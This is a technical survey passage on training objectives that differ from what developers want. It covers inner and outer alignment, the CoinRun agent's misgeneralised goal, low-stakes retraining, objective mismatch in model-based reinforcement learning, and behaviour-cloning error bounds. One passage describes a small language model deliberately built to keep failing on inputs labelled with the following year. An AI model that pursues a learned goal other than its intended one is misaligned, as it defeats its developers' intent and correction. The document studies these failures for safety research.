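*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes outer from inner alignment. Outer alignment is the match between the training objective and what the developers want. It fails, for example, when a recommender is trained to maximise clicks but its owners want satisfied readers. Inner alignment is the match between the training objective and the objective that the trained system pursues. The CoinRun agent is usually read as a failure of inner alignment, because it was rewarded for collecting coins but went elsewhere.

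Their definition of inner alignment may not cover the CoinRun result, because it applies only to systems that contain an objective and search for actions that score well on it. An agent might run right by following a set of reflexes, without any search. Langosco and colleagues avoid this question by defining a goal through behaviour. They ask whether the agent's path is more probable for something that maximises a reward than for a policy with no goal. They also found that the part of the CoinRun network that estimates future reward had learned a different stand-in for the coin from the part that chooses actions, so the agent may not have a single goal.

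The two problems can also be hard to distinguish. On the training levels, a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end have the same values, and the agent learns only from those values. Whether the developers chose the wrong reward or the agent learned the wrong goal depends on what the reward function would have given on levels outside the training set.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues against assuming that a system trained on a reward will pursue that reward. Training with a reward or a loss changes the system's parameters, making some behaviours more likely and others less. The resulting system may pursue the reward, but it need not. On this view, a developer should choose a loss for the behaviour it produces, and the loss need not fully describe what the developer wants.

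Several of the results above fit Turner's account. Brown and Young's agents kept preferences that their latest reward did not support. Kang and colleagues' image classifier gave cautious predictions on images unlike its training data because of how squared error interacts with the network's layers, although training had not rewarded caution on such images. Even if Turner is right, a developer who treats the loss as a tool must still predict what behavior it will produce on inputs outside the training data, and so far researchers can do this only in small, controlled settings.

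### When average performance is enough

A developer can avoid some of this prediction if mistakes do little harm. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average performance over a long period counts. The developer can then keep retraining the system on the inputs it receives. Unfamiliar inputs soon become training data, and the errors made in the meantime do little damage.

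Suppose a warehouse system makes 1,000 decisions a day, and a bad one costs at most 5 dollars. If a new kind of order causes errors all day until the system is retrained overnight, the loss is at most 5,000 dollars. Ten such days a year would cost at most 50,000 dollars, or about 14 cents per decision averaged over the year. If one bad decision could burn the warehouse down, retraining overnight would be too late to prevent the loss, even if the average cost per decision were the same.

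The condition deals with rare failures on new inputs, but it doesn't supply a good training objective. If the warehouse rewards fast packing and never records broken goods, nightly retraining will make the system pack faster. The errors must also show up in the data soon enough for someone to correct them.

A system whose retraining fixes only the latest errors can keep failing as its inputs change. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model deliberately built to fail this way. After each round of retraining, the model improved on questions labelled with one year but still answered none labelled with the following year. Such a system fails again each time its inputs change, so its average performance depends on how often they change and how long each correction takes.

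## Learned models of a system used to control it

Each movement of a robot changes the situation in which it has to act next, whereas a depot's order doesn't affect next week's demand. To choose well, the robot needs to predict where a series of actions would lead. Model-based reinforcement learning makes these predictions with a dynamics model, which predicts a system's next state from its current state and an action. Model-free methods adjust a policy directly from the rewards it receives, and they usually need more trials on the real system.

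Developers usually train the dynamics model on log loss or squared error, but they judge the controller by the total reward it earns. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "objective mismatch" for this difference.

### Learning a model and planning with it

Cartpole is a standard test problem in which a cart moves along a track to keep a pole upright. The state consists of the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. The action is a push on the cart.

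Training is a loop. The controller starts by pushing the cart at random and recording transitions, each made up of a state $s$, an action $a$ and the next state $s'$. The developer then fits the model's parameters $\theta$ to the $N$ transitions by maximum likelihood:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^N \log p_\theta(s_i'\,|\,s_i,a_i).$$

Next, the controller searches for the actions that earn the highest total reward $r$ when it simulates them in the model:

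$$\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+T}} \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i,a_i).$$

Lambert and colleagues used an existing method called PETS. On cartpole, its planner draws 400 sequences of 25 actions, simulates each one, keeps the best 40 and draws new sequences that resemble them. After five rounds, the controller carries out the first action of the resulting plan, observes the real next state and plans again. The developer then adds the new transitions to the dataset, refits the model and repeats the process.

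The reward appears only in the planning step. Lambert and colleagues trace this separation between model training and planning to system identification, in which engineers fit models to machines and industrial processes. These engineers assume they can collect practically unlimited data covering every state and action, so the model will be accurate everywhere. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, researchers aim to use few trials, and the data cluster along paths the controller has already tried.

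### What a small prediction error guarantees

Accuracy is worth aiming for because a sufficiently accurate model gives a close estimate of how well any policy will perform. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward $t$ steps in the future is weighted by $\gamma^t$. The value of a policy is its expected total weighted reward, which is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 for $\gamma=0.99$.

Suppose also that, for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within a total variation distance $e$ of the true one. At any one step, this error changes the expected value of the next state by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$, because values range from 0 to $1/(1-\gamma)$. The same error can occur at every later step, where it counts for less. Adding up the steps gives a limit on the difference between the value $\hat V$ in the model and the true value $V$:

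$$|\hat V-V|\le(\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots)\frac{e}{1-\gamma}=\frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For $\gamma=0.99$ and $e=0.001$, the limit is 9.9, or about 10 out of a possible 100.

Some errors come close to this limit. For example, a walking robot might earn 1 at each step and have a 0.1% chance per step of falling, after which it earns nothing. A model that omits falls predicts a value of 100, while the true value is 91. An equally large error about the clouds overhead doesn't change the model's estimate of the robot's value.

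The guarantee is useful only when the model is very accurate. If $e$ is 0.01, the limit is 99 on a scale that ends at 100, which rules out almost nothing. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.000002 nats is small enough to guarantee $e\le0.001$. A divergence of 0.02 nats, which gave a useful guarantee for a single decision, gives a limit of 990 here. Shorter horizons require less accuracy. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $e=0.001$, the limit is 0.09 out of 10.

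In practice, the developer can only measure the model's error on transitions that an earlier policy collected. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 46 papers, gives a version of the bound for this case. It adds a term that grows as the new policy differs more from the one that collected the data. Keeping that term small means keeping the policy nearly the same, but training is meant to improve it.

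A planner also tends to choose plans that the model overestimates. Suppose 399 plans have a true value of 50 and one has a true value of 60, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest estimate among the 399 ordinary plans will be about 65 on average, so the planner will miss the better plan about four times in five. If the errors were the same for every plan, the planner would always choose the better one.

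### Likelihood and reward in simulation

To see whether likelihood predicts reward, Lambert and colleagues collected 1,000 models of cartpole and 2,400 models of half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. For each model, they measured the average reward over ten trials and the likelihood the model assigned to three kinds of data: expert trials with very high reward, trials by PETS, and transitions from across the whole range of states and actions.

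| Data used to measure likelihood | Correlation with reward, cartpole | Correlation with reward, half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert trials | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| PETS's own trials | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Whole range of states and actions | −0.06 | 0.19 |

On cartpole, the correlation disappears as the data spread beyond the states that a good controller visits. Half-cheetah doesn't follow this pattern. Its models form two clusters on the expert data. Lambert and colleagues connect these clusters with early trials in which the runner got into a position it couldn't recover from.

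They argue that the correlation would be perfect if the method's assumptions held. That is a demanding standard, because reward on cartpole stops at about 180. Once a model is good enough to reach that reward, a better likelihood can't raise it further. In one of their learning curves, the reward reached 180 well before the log loss reached its minimum. This kind of gap lowers the correlation without making the controller worse.

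In other experiments, Lambert and colleagues trained cartpole models on data from the whole range of states and tested the controller after each pass through the data. The reward peaked and later fell, while the loss on held-out data was still slowly improving after 500 passes. Choosing the model with the lowest held-out loss would therefore have produced a worse controller than choosing an earlier model.

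The choice of held-out data was part of the problem. The loss on transitions from PETS's own trials began to rise before the reward fell, so it could have served as a warning. Likelihood also correlated somewhat better with reward when Lambert and colleagues calculated it on unbroken stretches of a trial instead of on shuffled transitions. A planner needs a series of predictions that are consistent with one another, and a single outlier can dominate the loss on a small shuffled batch.

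On cartpole, networks that output a distribution and were trained on likelihood earned more reward than networks trained on squared error, which never reached full performance.

Lambert and colleagues searched for a model with a good likelihood but a poor reward. They started with a cartpole model that gave a reward of 176 and changed only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. They used a search algorithm to find changes that lowered the reward, heavily penalizing any drop in likelihood on held-out data. The reward fell to 98, averaged over five trials, while the likelihood rose slightly. Along an expert's path, the altered model led to nearly the same planned actions as the original except around the 25th step.

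This proves that likelihood alone doesn't rule out a bad controller, even on a very simple task. Because the search was designed to find one, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces bad controllers.

### Weighting the transitions that matter

If a model's accuracy matters more in some states than in others, the developer can weight the training loss accordingly. Lambert and colleagues gave each cartpole transition a weight proportional to $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is its distance from the nearest point on an expert's path. With small datasets, the controller performed better than one whose model was trained without the weights. With larger datasets, its results varied more.

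The model still has to make accurate predictions for states near the path. When Lambert and colleagues trained only on transitions very close to it, the controller did worse, because its planner is partly random and it couldn't correct small departures. The method also requires an expert's path, and a developer who already has one has largely solved the task. Weighting transitions by their reward would avoid this requirement, but Lambert and colleagues expect it to work poorly because the highest rewards are usually near the goal. Training would then give little weight to the states that the controller has to pass through to get there.

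Later methods use the current policy in place of the expert. Wei and colleagues call this family distribution correction. The model maximises a weighted likelihood,

$$\max_{\hat M}\ \mathbb{E}\big[w(s,a,s')\log\hat M(s'|s,a)\big],$$

where $\hat M$ is the learned model and the weight $w$ is larger for transitions that the current policy is likely to produce. This is importance weighting with a target that moves as the policy improves. It addresses a real weakness, because a model trained equally on all past data predicts the most recent transitions worse than the rest. The survey describes several such methods that beat ordinary likelihood training in simulated robot tasks.

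Its other three families change what the model has to predict or how the developer trains it:

| Family | How it changes training |
|---|---|
| Distribution correction | Gives more weight to transitions that matter to the policy |
| Value equivalence | Scores a predicted state by its value, not its details |
| Control as inference | Trains the model and policy on related objectives, often a single shared one |
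| Differentiable planning | Adjusts the model according to the results of planning with it |

### Predicting values instead of states

The value function $V(s)$ gives the expected future reward from a state $s$. A controller that uses its model only to estimate values doesn't need the predicted states to be right, provided that their values are. The value-aware loss, which Farahmand and colleagues proposed in 2017, therefore compares the expected value of the next state in reality with its expected value in the model:

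$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim M}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat M}[V(s')]\Big|^2.$$

Suppose a car's state consists of its distance from the edge of the road and the cloud cover. Each extra metre from the edge adds 10 to the state's value, and cloud cover has no effect on it. One model's only error is 0.1 metres in the distance, and another's is 2 units in the cloud cover. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 4, so ordinary training strongly favours the first model. Their value-aware losses are 1 and 0, so value-aware training favours the second, whose error doesn't affect the value.

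Because the true value function is unknown at the start, the original method optimises for the worst case among many possible value functions. This is difficult, and the successor method uses the latest estimate instead. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, takes a similar approach. It uses a tree search to improve its value estimates and trains its model to predict values and rewards. Wei and colleagues write that it outperformed earlier leading systems in board games and in large tasks with image inputs.

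A model is value-equivalent to reality if it gives the right expected next value for every policy and value function in a chosen set. Many models can meet this condition when the set is small. Suppose an action always leads to a state worth 5, while the model predicts an even chance of a state worth 0 or one worth 10. The expected value is right, so the value-aware loss is zero. The log loss is infinite, because the model assigns zero probability to the state that occurs. If the task changes so that this state is worth 8 while the other two values stay the same, the model still predicts 5.

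Adding policies and value functions to the set rules out more of these wrong models, until only the true one remains. In tests on small problems with limited-capacity models, larger sets of value functions improved performance.

### When the value estimate is wrong

Value-aware losses depend on a value estimate that is often poor, especially early in training. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Voelcker, Liao and colleagues, 2022) explains that the value network also assigns values to states for which it has no data, and these can be nonsensical. If such a state has the right estimated value, the loss doesn't penalise the model for predicting it, and training may even move predictions further into unexplored regions. When the value estimates later change, the errors in those regions can suddenly become huge. Real value functions also have flat areas and sharp ridges,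 which make the loss hard to minimise.

Voelcker and colleagues' remedy, VaGraM, uses the slope of the value function instead of its level. For a real next state $s'$ and a predicted one $\hat s$, the implemented loss is

$$\sum_j\left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_j}(s')\,(\hat s_j-s_j')\right)^2,$$

where $j$ runs over the components of the state. It is squared error with each component scaled by how much it affects the value near the real outcome. For the car, the slopes are 10 and 0, so the losses are again 1 and 0. A prediction far from the real state now incurs a large loss whatever value it happens to have, as long as the state differs in a component that matters. The slope still comes from the estimated value function, but only at states where there are data.

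VaGraM helped most when the model couldn't represent everything. Voelcker and colleagues replaced the loss in MBPO, a leading model-based method that trains on likelihood, with their own. On a simulated hopping robot, the likelihood version quickly got worse as they made the model smaller, while the VaGraM version stayed stable. They also added to the state irrelevant components that behaved in complicated ways. Both versions did worse, but with 15 such components VaGraM still made some forward progress, while the likelihood version did no better than random actions. On the ordinary tasks, the two performed about equally, except that VaGraM did better on a four-legged robot called Ant.

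As with task-based fitting for one-shot decisions, training on the task helps when the model is misspecified, though not in every test. Wei and colleagues describe a method that trains the model to reproduce the direction in which the policy should change. In a simple control problem, it did much better than likelihood training when there were irrelevant components, and worse when there were none. In more complex simulated robots, it only matched likelihood training, with or without irrelevant components.

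### Optimistic and pessimistic models

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train the model and the policy on one objective. Let $\tau$ be a whole sequence of states and actions, $R(\tau)$ its total reward, and $p(\tau)$ and $q(\tau)$ its probabilities in reality and in the model under the same policy. If rewards are positive, then for any model and any policy,

$$\log\mathbb{E}_p[R(\tau)]\ge\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log R(\tau)+\log\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\right].$$

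The left side is the logarithm of the expected reward in reality, which is what the developer wants to increase. The right side is a lower bound on the left, so changing the model or the policy to raise the right side also raises the minimum expected reward in reality.

The best guarantee comes from an optimistic model rather than the most accurate one. This model multiplies each sequence's true probability by its reward and rescales. Suppose a policy has an even chance of earning 9 or 1, so its expected reward is 5. With an accurate model, the right side is $\tfrac12\log 9$, which guarantees an expected reward of only 3. The optimistic model gives the better outcome a probability of 0.9, which raises the guarantee to exactly 5. The term $\log(p/q)$ prevents overestimation by penalising sequences that the model makes too likely.

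The true probabilities are unknown, so Eysenbach and colleagues estimate $\log(p/q)$ from the output of a classifier trained to distinguish real transitions from simulated ones. They also break the bound into single-step rewards, which makes it easier to use but looser. The guarantee holds only if the classifier is perfect.

In a small grid world, the method learned faster than a standard algorithm with access to the exact dynamics, probably because the optimistic model helped it find the goal. In another grid, the model was too coarse to represent obstacles, and the classifier term steered the policy away from places where the predictions were unreliable. Without that term, the policy directed the agent into a wall.

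On simulated robots, however, the classifier term made performance worse, because it discourages the policy from exploring places that the model doesn't yet predict well. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore left it out of the policy's reward and used the new objective only to train the model. This version, which has no guarantee, roughly matched MBPO on three locomotion tasks and beat it on all four object-manipulation tasks. In one simulation, the learned model made a puck slide towards the robot's arm before the arm touched it, which is physically wrong but may have made the task easier to learn.

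Optimism is dangerous when the controller has only a fixed dataset and can't test its plans. RAMBO, which Wei and colleagues group with value-equivalence methods, gives the model the opposite bias. It trains the model both for high likelihood on the recorded transitions and for low values on the transitions that the policy would encounter in simulation. The likelihood term keeps the model close to the data where they exist, but elsewhere the model becomes pessimistic, so the policy gains little by going there. RAMBO had the best overall results in a comparison on four simulated robot tasks with datasets of varying quality.

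### Training through the planner

Differentiable planning is the most direct remedy. It treats the planner as part of the system being trained and adjusts the model to improve the resulting policy:

$$\max_\theta J_M(\pi_\theta)\quad\text{where}\quad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi J_{\hat M_\theta}(\pi).$$

Here $J_M(\pi)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in reality and $J_{\hat M_\theta}(\pi)$ is its expected reward in the model. Some methods replace the real reward with a measure of how consistent the value estimates are with real transitions. To find the gradient, the developer must work out how a small change in the model would change the plan, as in decision-focused learning.

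One such method, Optimal Model Design, outperformed likelihood training on cartpole and a simulated robot when the model was small or the state contained distractions. Another matched the performance of Dreamer, a popular model-based system, on two simulated robot tasks with about a tenth of the data. Lambert and colleagues point out that such methods have been hard to scale to complex systems, and Wei and colleagues found few applications of them in reinforcement learning.

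### The case for accurate models

A model of how a system moves, if trained to maximise likelihood, can be reused for more than one goal within the range of its training data. Lambert and colleagues trained a cartpole model on trials that kept the cart at the centre of the track, then changed the reward so that the controller had to balance the pole elsewhere. The controller did well near the centre and worse further away, where there was little training data.

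A model trained for one task can also be useful for others. The optimistic models in *Mismatched No More* didn't slow down learning on dissimilar tasks in a grid world, and they sped it up on some similar ones. But a value-aware loss doesn't guarantee this. In the example of the state worth 5, the model became wrong as soon as the values changed.

A theoretical argument also favors accuracy. Wei and colleagues note that, from a Bayesian point of view, learning from single transitions keeps all the information a controller needs. But the best controller would have to account for all remaining uncertainty about the model, and computing such a controller is generally impossible. Practical methods ignore most of this uncertainty, and a planner can exploit the resulting errors. While still using likelihood, developers can reduce the damage by fitting several models and comparing their predictions,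 or by training on predictions several steps ahead.

Systems trained to predict their observations have also performed strongly. Dreamer-v3 learns partly by reconstructing what it observes, and Wei and colleagues cite it as an example of the previous state of the art in a comparison on 104 continuous control tasks. TD-MPC, which predicts values, rewards and its own internal summary of the next state, did substantially better. The two systems also differ in design, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reconstruction. A version of TD-MPC trained on 80 tasks at once improved as the developers enlarged the model, and training on many tasks nearly doubled its performance when they fine-tuned it on new ones. A loss that depends on the task therefore doesn't have to limit a model to one task if the model is trained on many.

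### Realistic people as training partners

A robot that works with people has to predict their behaviour as well as its own movements. Since practising with real people is slow and sometimes dangerous, developers often train the robot in simulation with a model of human behaviour, and choose the model that most closely reproduces recorded behaviour. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the most realistic model is also the most useful for training.

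Jiang and colleagues built eight models of drivers from recordings of German motorways and six models of people handing over an object. Some followed simple rules, others were neural networks trained on the recordings, and two of the driver models accelerated and steered at random. For each model, they trained a robot policy by reinforcement learning, then tested it against versions of all the models in its domain. They fitted the test versions, except the random drivers, to separate recordings.

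They then asked what would have happened if a developer had chosen the training partner by a measure of realism. If $R_{\text{best}}$, $R_{\text{worst}}$ and $R_{\text{chosen}}$ are the average test rewards of the best, worst and chosen policies, the regret is

$$\frac{R_{\text{best}}-R_{\text{chosen}}}{R_{\text{best}}-R_{\text{worst}}}.$$

No measure worked consistently. One averaged the differences between the model's and the recordings' distributions of simple features, such as speed and acceleration. On the motorway its regret was 0.00, so the model that scored best on it was also the best training partner. In the handover task its regret was 1.00, because the model closest to human behaviour by this measure was the worst of the six to train with. For the Fréchet distance, a common measure of how far generated data differ from real data, regret on the motorway ranged from 0.00 to 0.85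 when Jiang and colleagues changed only the size of the network that summarised the trajectories.

The driver model selected using the feature measure was unrealistic in other ways: it was a neural network with a crash rate of 63%, whereas the three rule-based driver models almost never crashed. Policies trained with rule-based drivers and tested with neural-network drivers generally did worse than policies trained with neural-network drivers and tested with rule-based ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficult partners teach a policy to cope with more situations. Difficulty alone isn't enough, since the random drivers crashed even more often and produced poor policies.

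The average test reward may exaggerate the value of training with reckless partners. It counts all eight driver models equally, and five of them often crash, so practising with bad drivers raises a policy's score even if real drivers are rarely so bad. But a similar result appeared in tests with one of the rule-based models, which drove sensibly. The policy that had trained with that type of driver earned an average reward of 26.9, and five policies trained with other types earned more. Each policy had only three training runs, and all the test partners were simulated, so it is unclear which policies would do best with real people.

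## Robots trained to copy demonstrations

A controller that plans with a learned model still needs a reward function. For many tasks, such as grasping an awkward object, showing a robot what to do is easier than writing a reward function. In behaviour cloning, an expert, either a person or an existing controller, performs the task while the developer records each state and the action the expert chose. The developer then trains a network to predict the action from the state.

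The training loss measures how closely the policy's actions match the expert's in states the expert reached. The task metric is the reward the robot receives when its own actions determine which states it reaches.

### How an error carries a policy off course

Suppose a robot walks along a narrow walkway for 100 steps and earns one point for each step it completes. In states that the demonstrations cover, its policy picks a wrong action 0.1% of the time. A wrong action takes the robot off the walkway, into states that no demonstration covers, and it earns nothing for the rest of the trial. The robot then loses 4.9 of the 100 points on average. If each mistake lost only the point for that step, the average loss would be 0.1. On a walkway of 200 steps, the average loss rises to about 19 points, nearly four times as much, because the robot has more chances to fall and can lose more points when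 it falls.

Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the loss can't grow faster than this. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate their bound. Let $H$ be the number of steps, $R$ the largest possible total reward, and $J(\pi)$ the expected total reward of policy $\pi$. Let $L$ be the probability, averaged over steps, that the learned policy $\hat\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ in a state that the expert reached. Then, up to a constant,

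$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\lesssim R\,H\,L.$$

The chance of at least one disagreement in $H$ steps is at most $HL$, and a disagreement reduces the total reward by at most $R$. If the robot can receive a reward of 1 at each step, $R$ equals $H$ and the gap can grow with the square of $H$. Ross and Bagnell also showed that a system with only three states can reach this limit.

If training chooses from a finite policy class $\Pi$ that contains the expert, the error rate $L$ after $n$ demonstrations is at most about $\log|\Pi|/n$. With 10,000 demonstrations and about 22,000 policies ($\log|\Pi| \approx 10$), this limit is 0.001. For 100 steps with a reward of up to 1 per step, the classical bound on the gap is therefore about 10.

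### Asking the expert about the learner's states

The DAgger (dataset aggregation) algorithm collects training data in the states that the learned policy reaches. The policy controls the robot, and the expert labels each state along the way with the right action. The developer adds these labelled states to the dataset, retrains the policy and repeats the process. On the walkway, the dataset would soon include states near the edge, labelled with a step back towards the middle.

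DAgger's benefit depends on whether the expert could recover from a mistake. Let $\mu$ be the most points that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger's bound is about $\mu H\log|\Pi|/n$. If a mistake loses at most 1 point, the bound is 0.1 in the example, a hundredth of the classical bound. If the robot can't get back onto the walkway, $\mu$ can be as large as 100, which raises DAgger's bound to 10, the same as the classical bound.

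DAgger also needs an expert available throughout training, which can be expensive or impossible to arrange. Most developers still use only recorded demonstrations.

### Errors per step and errors per trial

Foster and colleagues showed that behaviour cloning on recorded demonstrations can have a much better guarantee than the classical one. If the policy minimises log loss, the expert is deterministic and the class contains the expert, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

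$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Without the constants, this is 0.1 in the example, the same as DAgger's bound in the favourable case. With the constants and a 5% chance of failure, it is 1.1. The gap now grows in proportion to $H$ only because the total reward $R$ does.

The step that changes is the one from prediction error to reward. The classical argument limits the error rate per step and then multiplies by the number of steps. The new argument limits the share of whole trials that contain any disagreement. Adding up the log loss over a trial gives minus the log probability of all the expert's actions in it, so training on log loss is maximum likelihood for whole trials. Standard results then limit the distance between the learned policy's distribution of trials, $p$, and the expert's, $q$. The measure here is the squared Hellinger distance,

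$$D^2(p,q)=\sum_\tau\left(\sqrt{p(\tau)}-\sqrt{q(\tau)}\right)^2\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where the sum runs over all possible trials $\tau$. The limit does not contain $H$. When the expert is deterministic, the chance that a trial contains a disagreement is at most $4D^2$, and such a trial costs at most $R$.

This chance is the same whether the expert or the learned policy controls the robot, because a trial without any disagreement is equally likely under both. The argument therefore doesn't need to account separately for the unfamiliar states the learned policy reaches.

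In the example, the classical argument allows errors on 0.1% of steps, and so in up to 10% of trials. The new argument allows errors in only about 0.1% of trials. A policy like the one on the walkway, which errs in 9.5% of trials, would disagree with the expert in about 950 of the 10,000 demonstrations, so training would instead produce a policy that fits them all.

This argument doesn't require log loss. Foster and colleagues prove a similar bound for a policy that minimises the number of disagreements with the demonstrations, provided that every policy in the class is deterministic and the fit is exact. But developers can't use gradient descent to minimise an error count, and log loss also works for policies that choose actions at random.

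Sharing parameters across steps matters more. If the policy has separate parameters for each of the 100 steps, and the class for each step has log size 10, the whole class has log size 1,000 and the bound returns to about 10. DAgger can still achieve about 0.1 in that case if each mistake loses at most 1 point. Foster and colleagues prove that, with shared parameters, no method can improve on a gap proportional to $H/n$ for every problem, even if it can query the expert.

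An expert that randomises its actions is harder to copy. The gap may then shrink only at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of $H$, again even if the expert answers questions.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and BeamRider, an Atari game. The experts were networks trained by reinforcement learning. Each imitator had the same architecture as its expert but started from new random parameters, so the policy class contained the expert. Trials lasted from 50 to 500 steps, and the researchers rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average total was at most 1 at every length. After this rescaling, the new bound doesn't depend on trial length, while the classical one grows in proportion to it.

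On Walker2d, the gap between expert and imitator hardly changed with length. On BeamRider it shrank slightly, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more examples. These results fit the new bound and don't contradict the old one, because the old bound describes the worst case, and a task that tolerates mistakes may stay far from it. In another test, a small language model copied a second model that closed brackets in the right order, and the gap grew with length. Longer strings of brackets require a more complex policy, which increased the effective size of the policy class.

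The choice of loss also affected how useful held-out loss would have been for monitoring training. In one Walker2d run, held-out log loss predicted reward well. When Foster and colleagues trained on squared error instead, some policies with roughly the same held-out loss earned different rewards. The finished policies performed about equally well with either loss.

### When the policy class doesn't contain the expert

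The policies a robot can learn often don't include the expert's. A person may react to something the robot's camera doesn't show, or remember earlier events when the policy sees only the present state. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study how much performance behaviour cloning loses in such cases in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. Their results also cover language models, because next-token prediction is behaviour cloning in which the state is the text so far.

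The best policy in the class now has some distance from the expert that no amount of data removes. Rohatgi and colleagues ask how much worse the trained policy can be, and write the guarantee as

$$D^2(\hat\pi,\pi^*)\le C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D^2(\pi,\pi^*)+\varepsilon_n,$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ shrinks to zero as data accumulate. With log loss, $C$ can grow at least in proportion to $H$. It can even be infinite if policies in the class give zero probability to something the expert does.

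Suppose a task takes 100 steps and is scored from 0 to 1, and the best policy's squared distance from the expert is 0.0001. Log loss might then select a policy whose squared distance is about 0.01. A policy's score can fall below the expert's by at most its unsquared distance, so the limit on the shortfall rises from 0.01 to 0.1.

A small example shows how a factor of $H$ can arise. Suppose the class contains two policies, and the developer compares them on 100 demonstrations of 100 steps each. The first policy disagrees with the expert once in each of 99 demonstrations. The second disagrees at every step of one demonstration and nowhere else. If every disagreement adds the same amount to the loss, training picks the first policy, because it has 99 disagreements and the second has 100. But if a single disagreement makes a trial fail, the first policy fails in 99% of trials and the second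 in 1%.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no loss that sums a term for each step can avoid a factor proportional to $H$. This includes the losses that DAgger-like methods use, so querying the expert more often doesn't remove the factor. They also give a modified log loss that reduces the factor to roughly $H$ when it would otherwise be larger.

The demonstrations contain enough information to do better. An existing statistical estimator keeps $C$ constant however long the trial, but it requires one optimisation inside another and is impractical for large models. Rohatgi and colleagues study a simplified class of sequence models, which apply softmax to a weighted sum of fixed features. They show that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm for this class can keep $C$ constant, or even make it grow much more slowly than a power of $H$.

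When each step has only two possible actions, an algorithm can reduce the factor to about $H/K$, for any constant $K$, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. With 100 steps and $K=10$, the factor would be 10 instead of 100, but the computation takes longer as $K$ increases.

### Averaging two good actions

Movements of a robot arm or steering wheel are continuous, and developers have traditionally trained policies for them on squared error. Suppose an obstacle is 1 metre wide, and demonstrators pass 1 metre from its centre, half on the left and half on the right. If the observation doesn't indicate which side a demonstrator will choose, the prediction that minimises squared error is the mean, which is straight ahead into the obstacle. If 70% of them go left, the mean is 0.4 metres to the left and the robot still hits it. The mean clears the edge only when more than 75% choose the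 same side.

A policy that learns the whole distribution of actions can choose one side. Diffusion policies do this by starting from random noise and removing it in stages, as diffusion models do with weather maps. Flow policies also start from noise, then take several small steps in directions predicted by a network. To train the network, the developer mixes an expert action $a$ with noise $z$ to get $ta+(1-t)z$, and the network learns to predict the direction $a-z$ from the noise to the action.

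These generative policies have been highly successful in robotics, and the usual explanation was that they avoid averaging. They do avoid it when the data contain several distinct good actions. In *Diffusion-2BC*, Machado and Antonelo (2026) trained policies on Claw, an artificial benchmark with several correct answers for the same input. Their diffusion policy also used a squared-error loss to help train its image features. Its error was about 85% lower than a regression policy's, but it was only about 10% better than an ordinary diffusion policy, so nearly all the improvement came from generating actions instead of averaging them.

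### Regression against generative policies

*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, December 2025) tested whether the same explanation holds for standard robot benchmarks by comparing flow policies with regression policies on 28 of them, including simulated kitchens, block pushing and tasks with language instructions. Earlier comparisons had often given the generative policies better networks, so this one used the same architectures for both.

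Regression then did about as well as flow on most tasks. Flow was more than 5% better on only a few tasks, mainly ones that require precision, such as inserting one part into another. Architecture usually mattered more than the choice between regression and flow.

To find out what helped on the precise tasks, Pan and colleagues built a policy that makes two predictions with one network. The first pass predicts the action from the observation $o$. The second receives the observation and a rough version of the action, and predicts the action again. Both passes train on squared error:

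$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\pi(o,0,0)-a\|^2+\|\pi(o,\,0.9a+0.1z,\,0.9)-a\|^2\big].$$

The last input indicates which pass the network is making. When the trained policy runs, the second pass receives the first prediction multiplied by 0.9, with no noise added. This policy doesn't learn a distribution of actions, but it essentially matched flow across the benchmarks while running the network twice per decision, compared with nine times for flow.

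The table gives success rates, in percent, on four groups of tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. For these tests, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned $\pi_0$, a large pretrained robot model.

| Policy | Object | Goal | Spatial | LIBERO 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (squared error) | 92.6 | 94.6 | 97.2 | 78.0 |
| Flow | 97.4 | 95.0 | 95.8 | 81.6 |
| Two-step regression | 95.8 | 95.2 | 97.6 | 82.2 |

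The two-step policy would not solve the obstacle problem. If demonstrators split evenly between left and right, its first prediction is straight ahead. Nothing in the second pass favors either side, so an ideally trained network would predict straight ahead again. The policy's success on the benchmarks suggests that they rarely include this problem.

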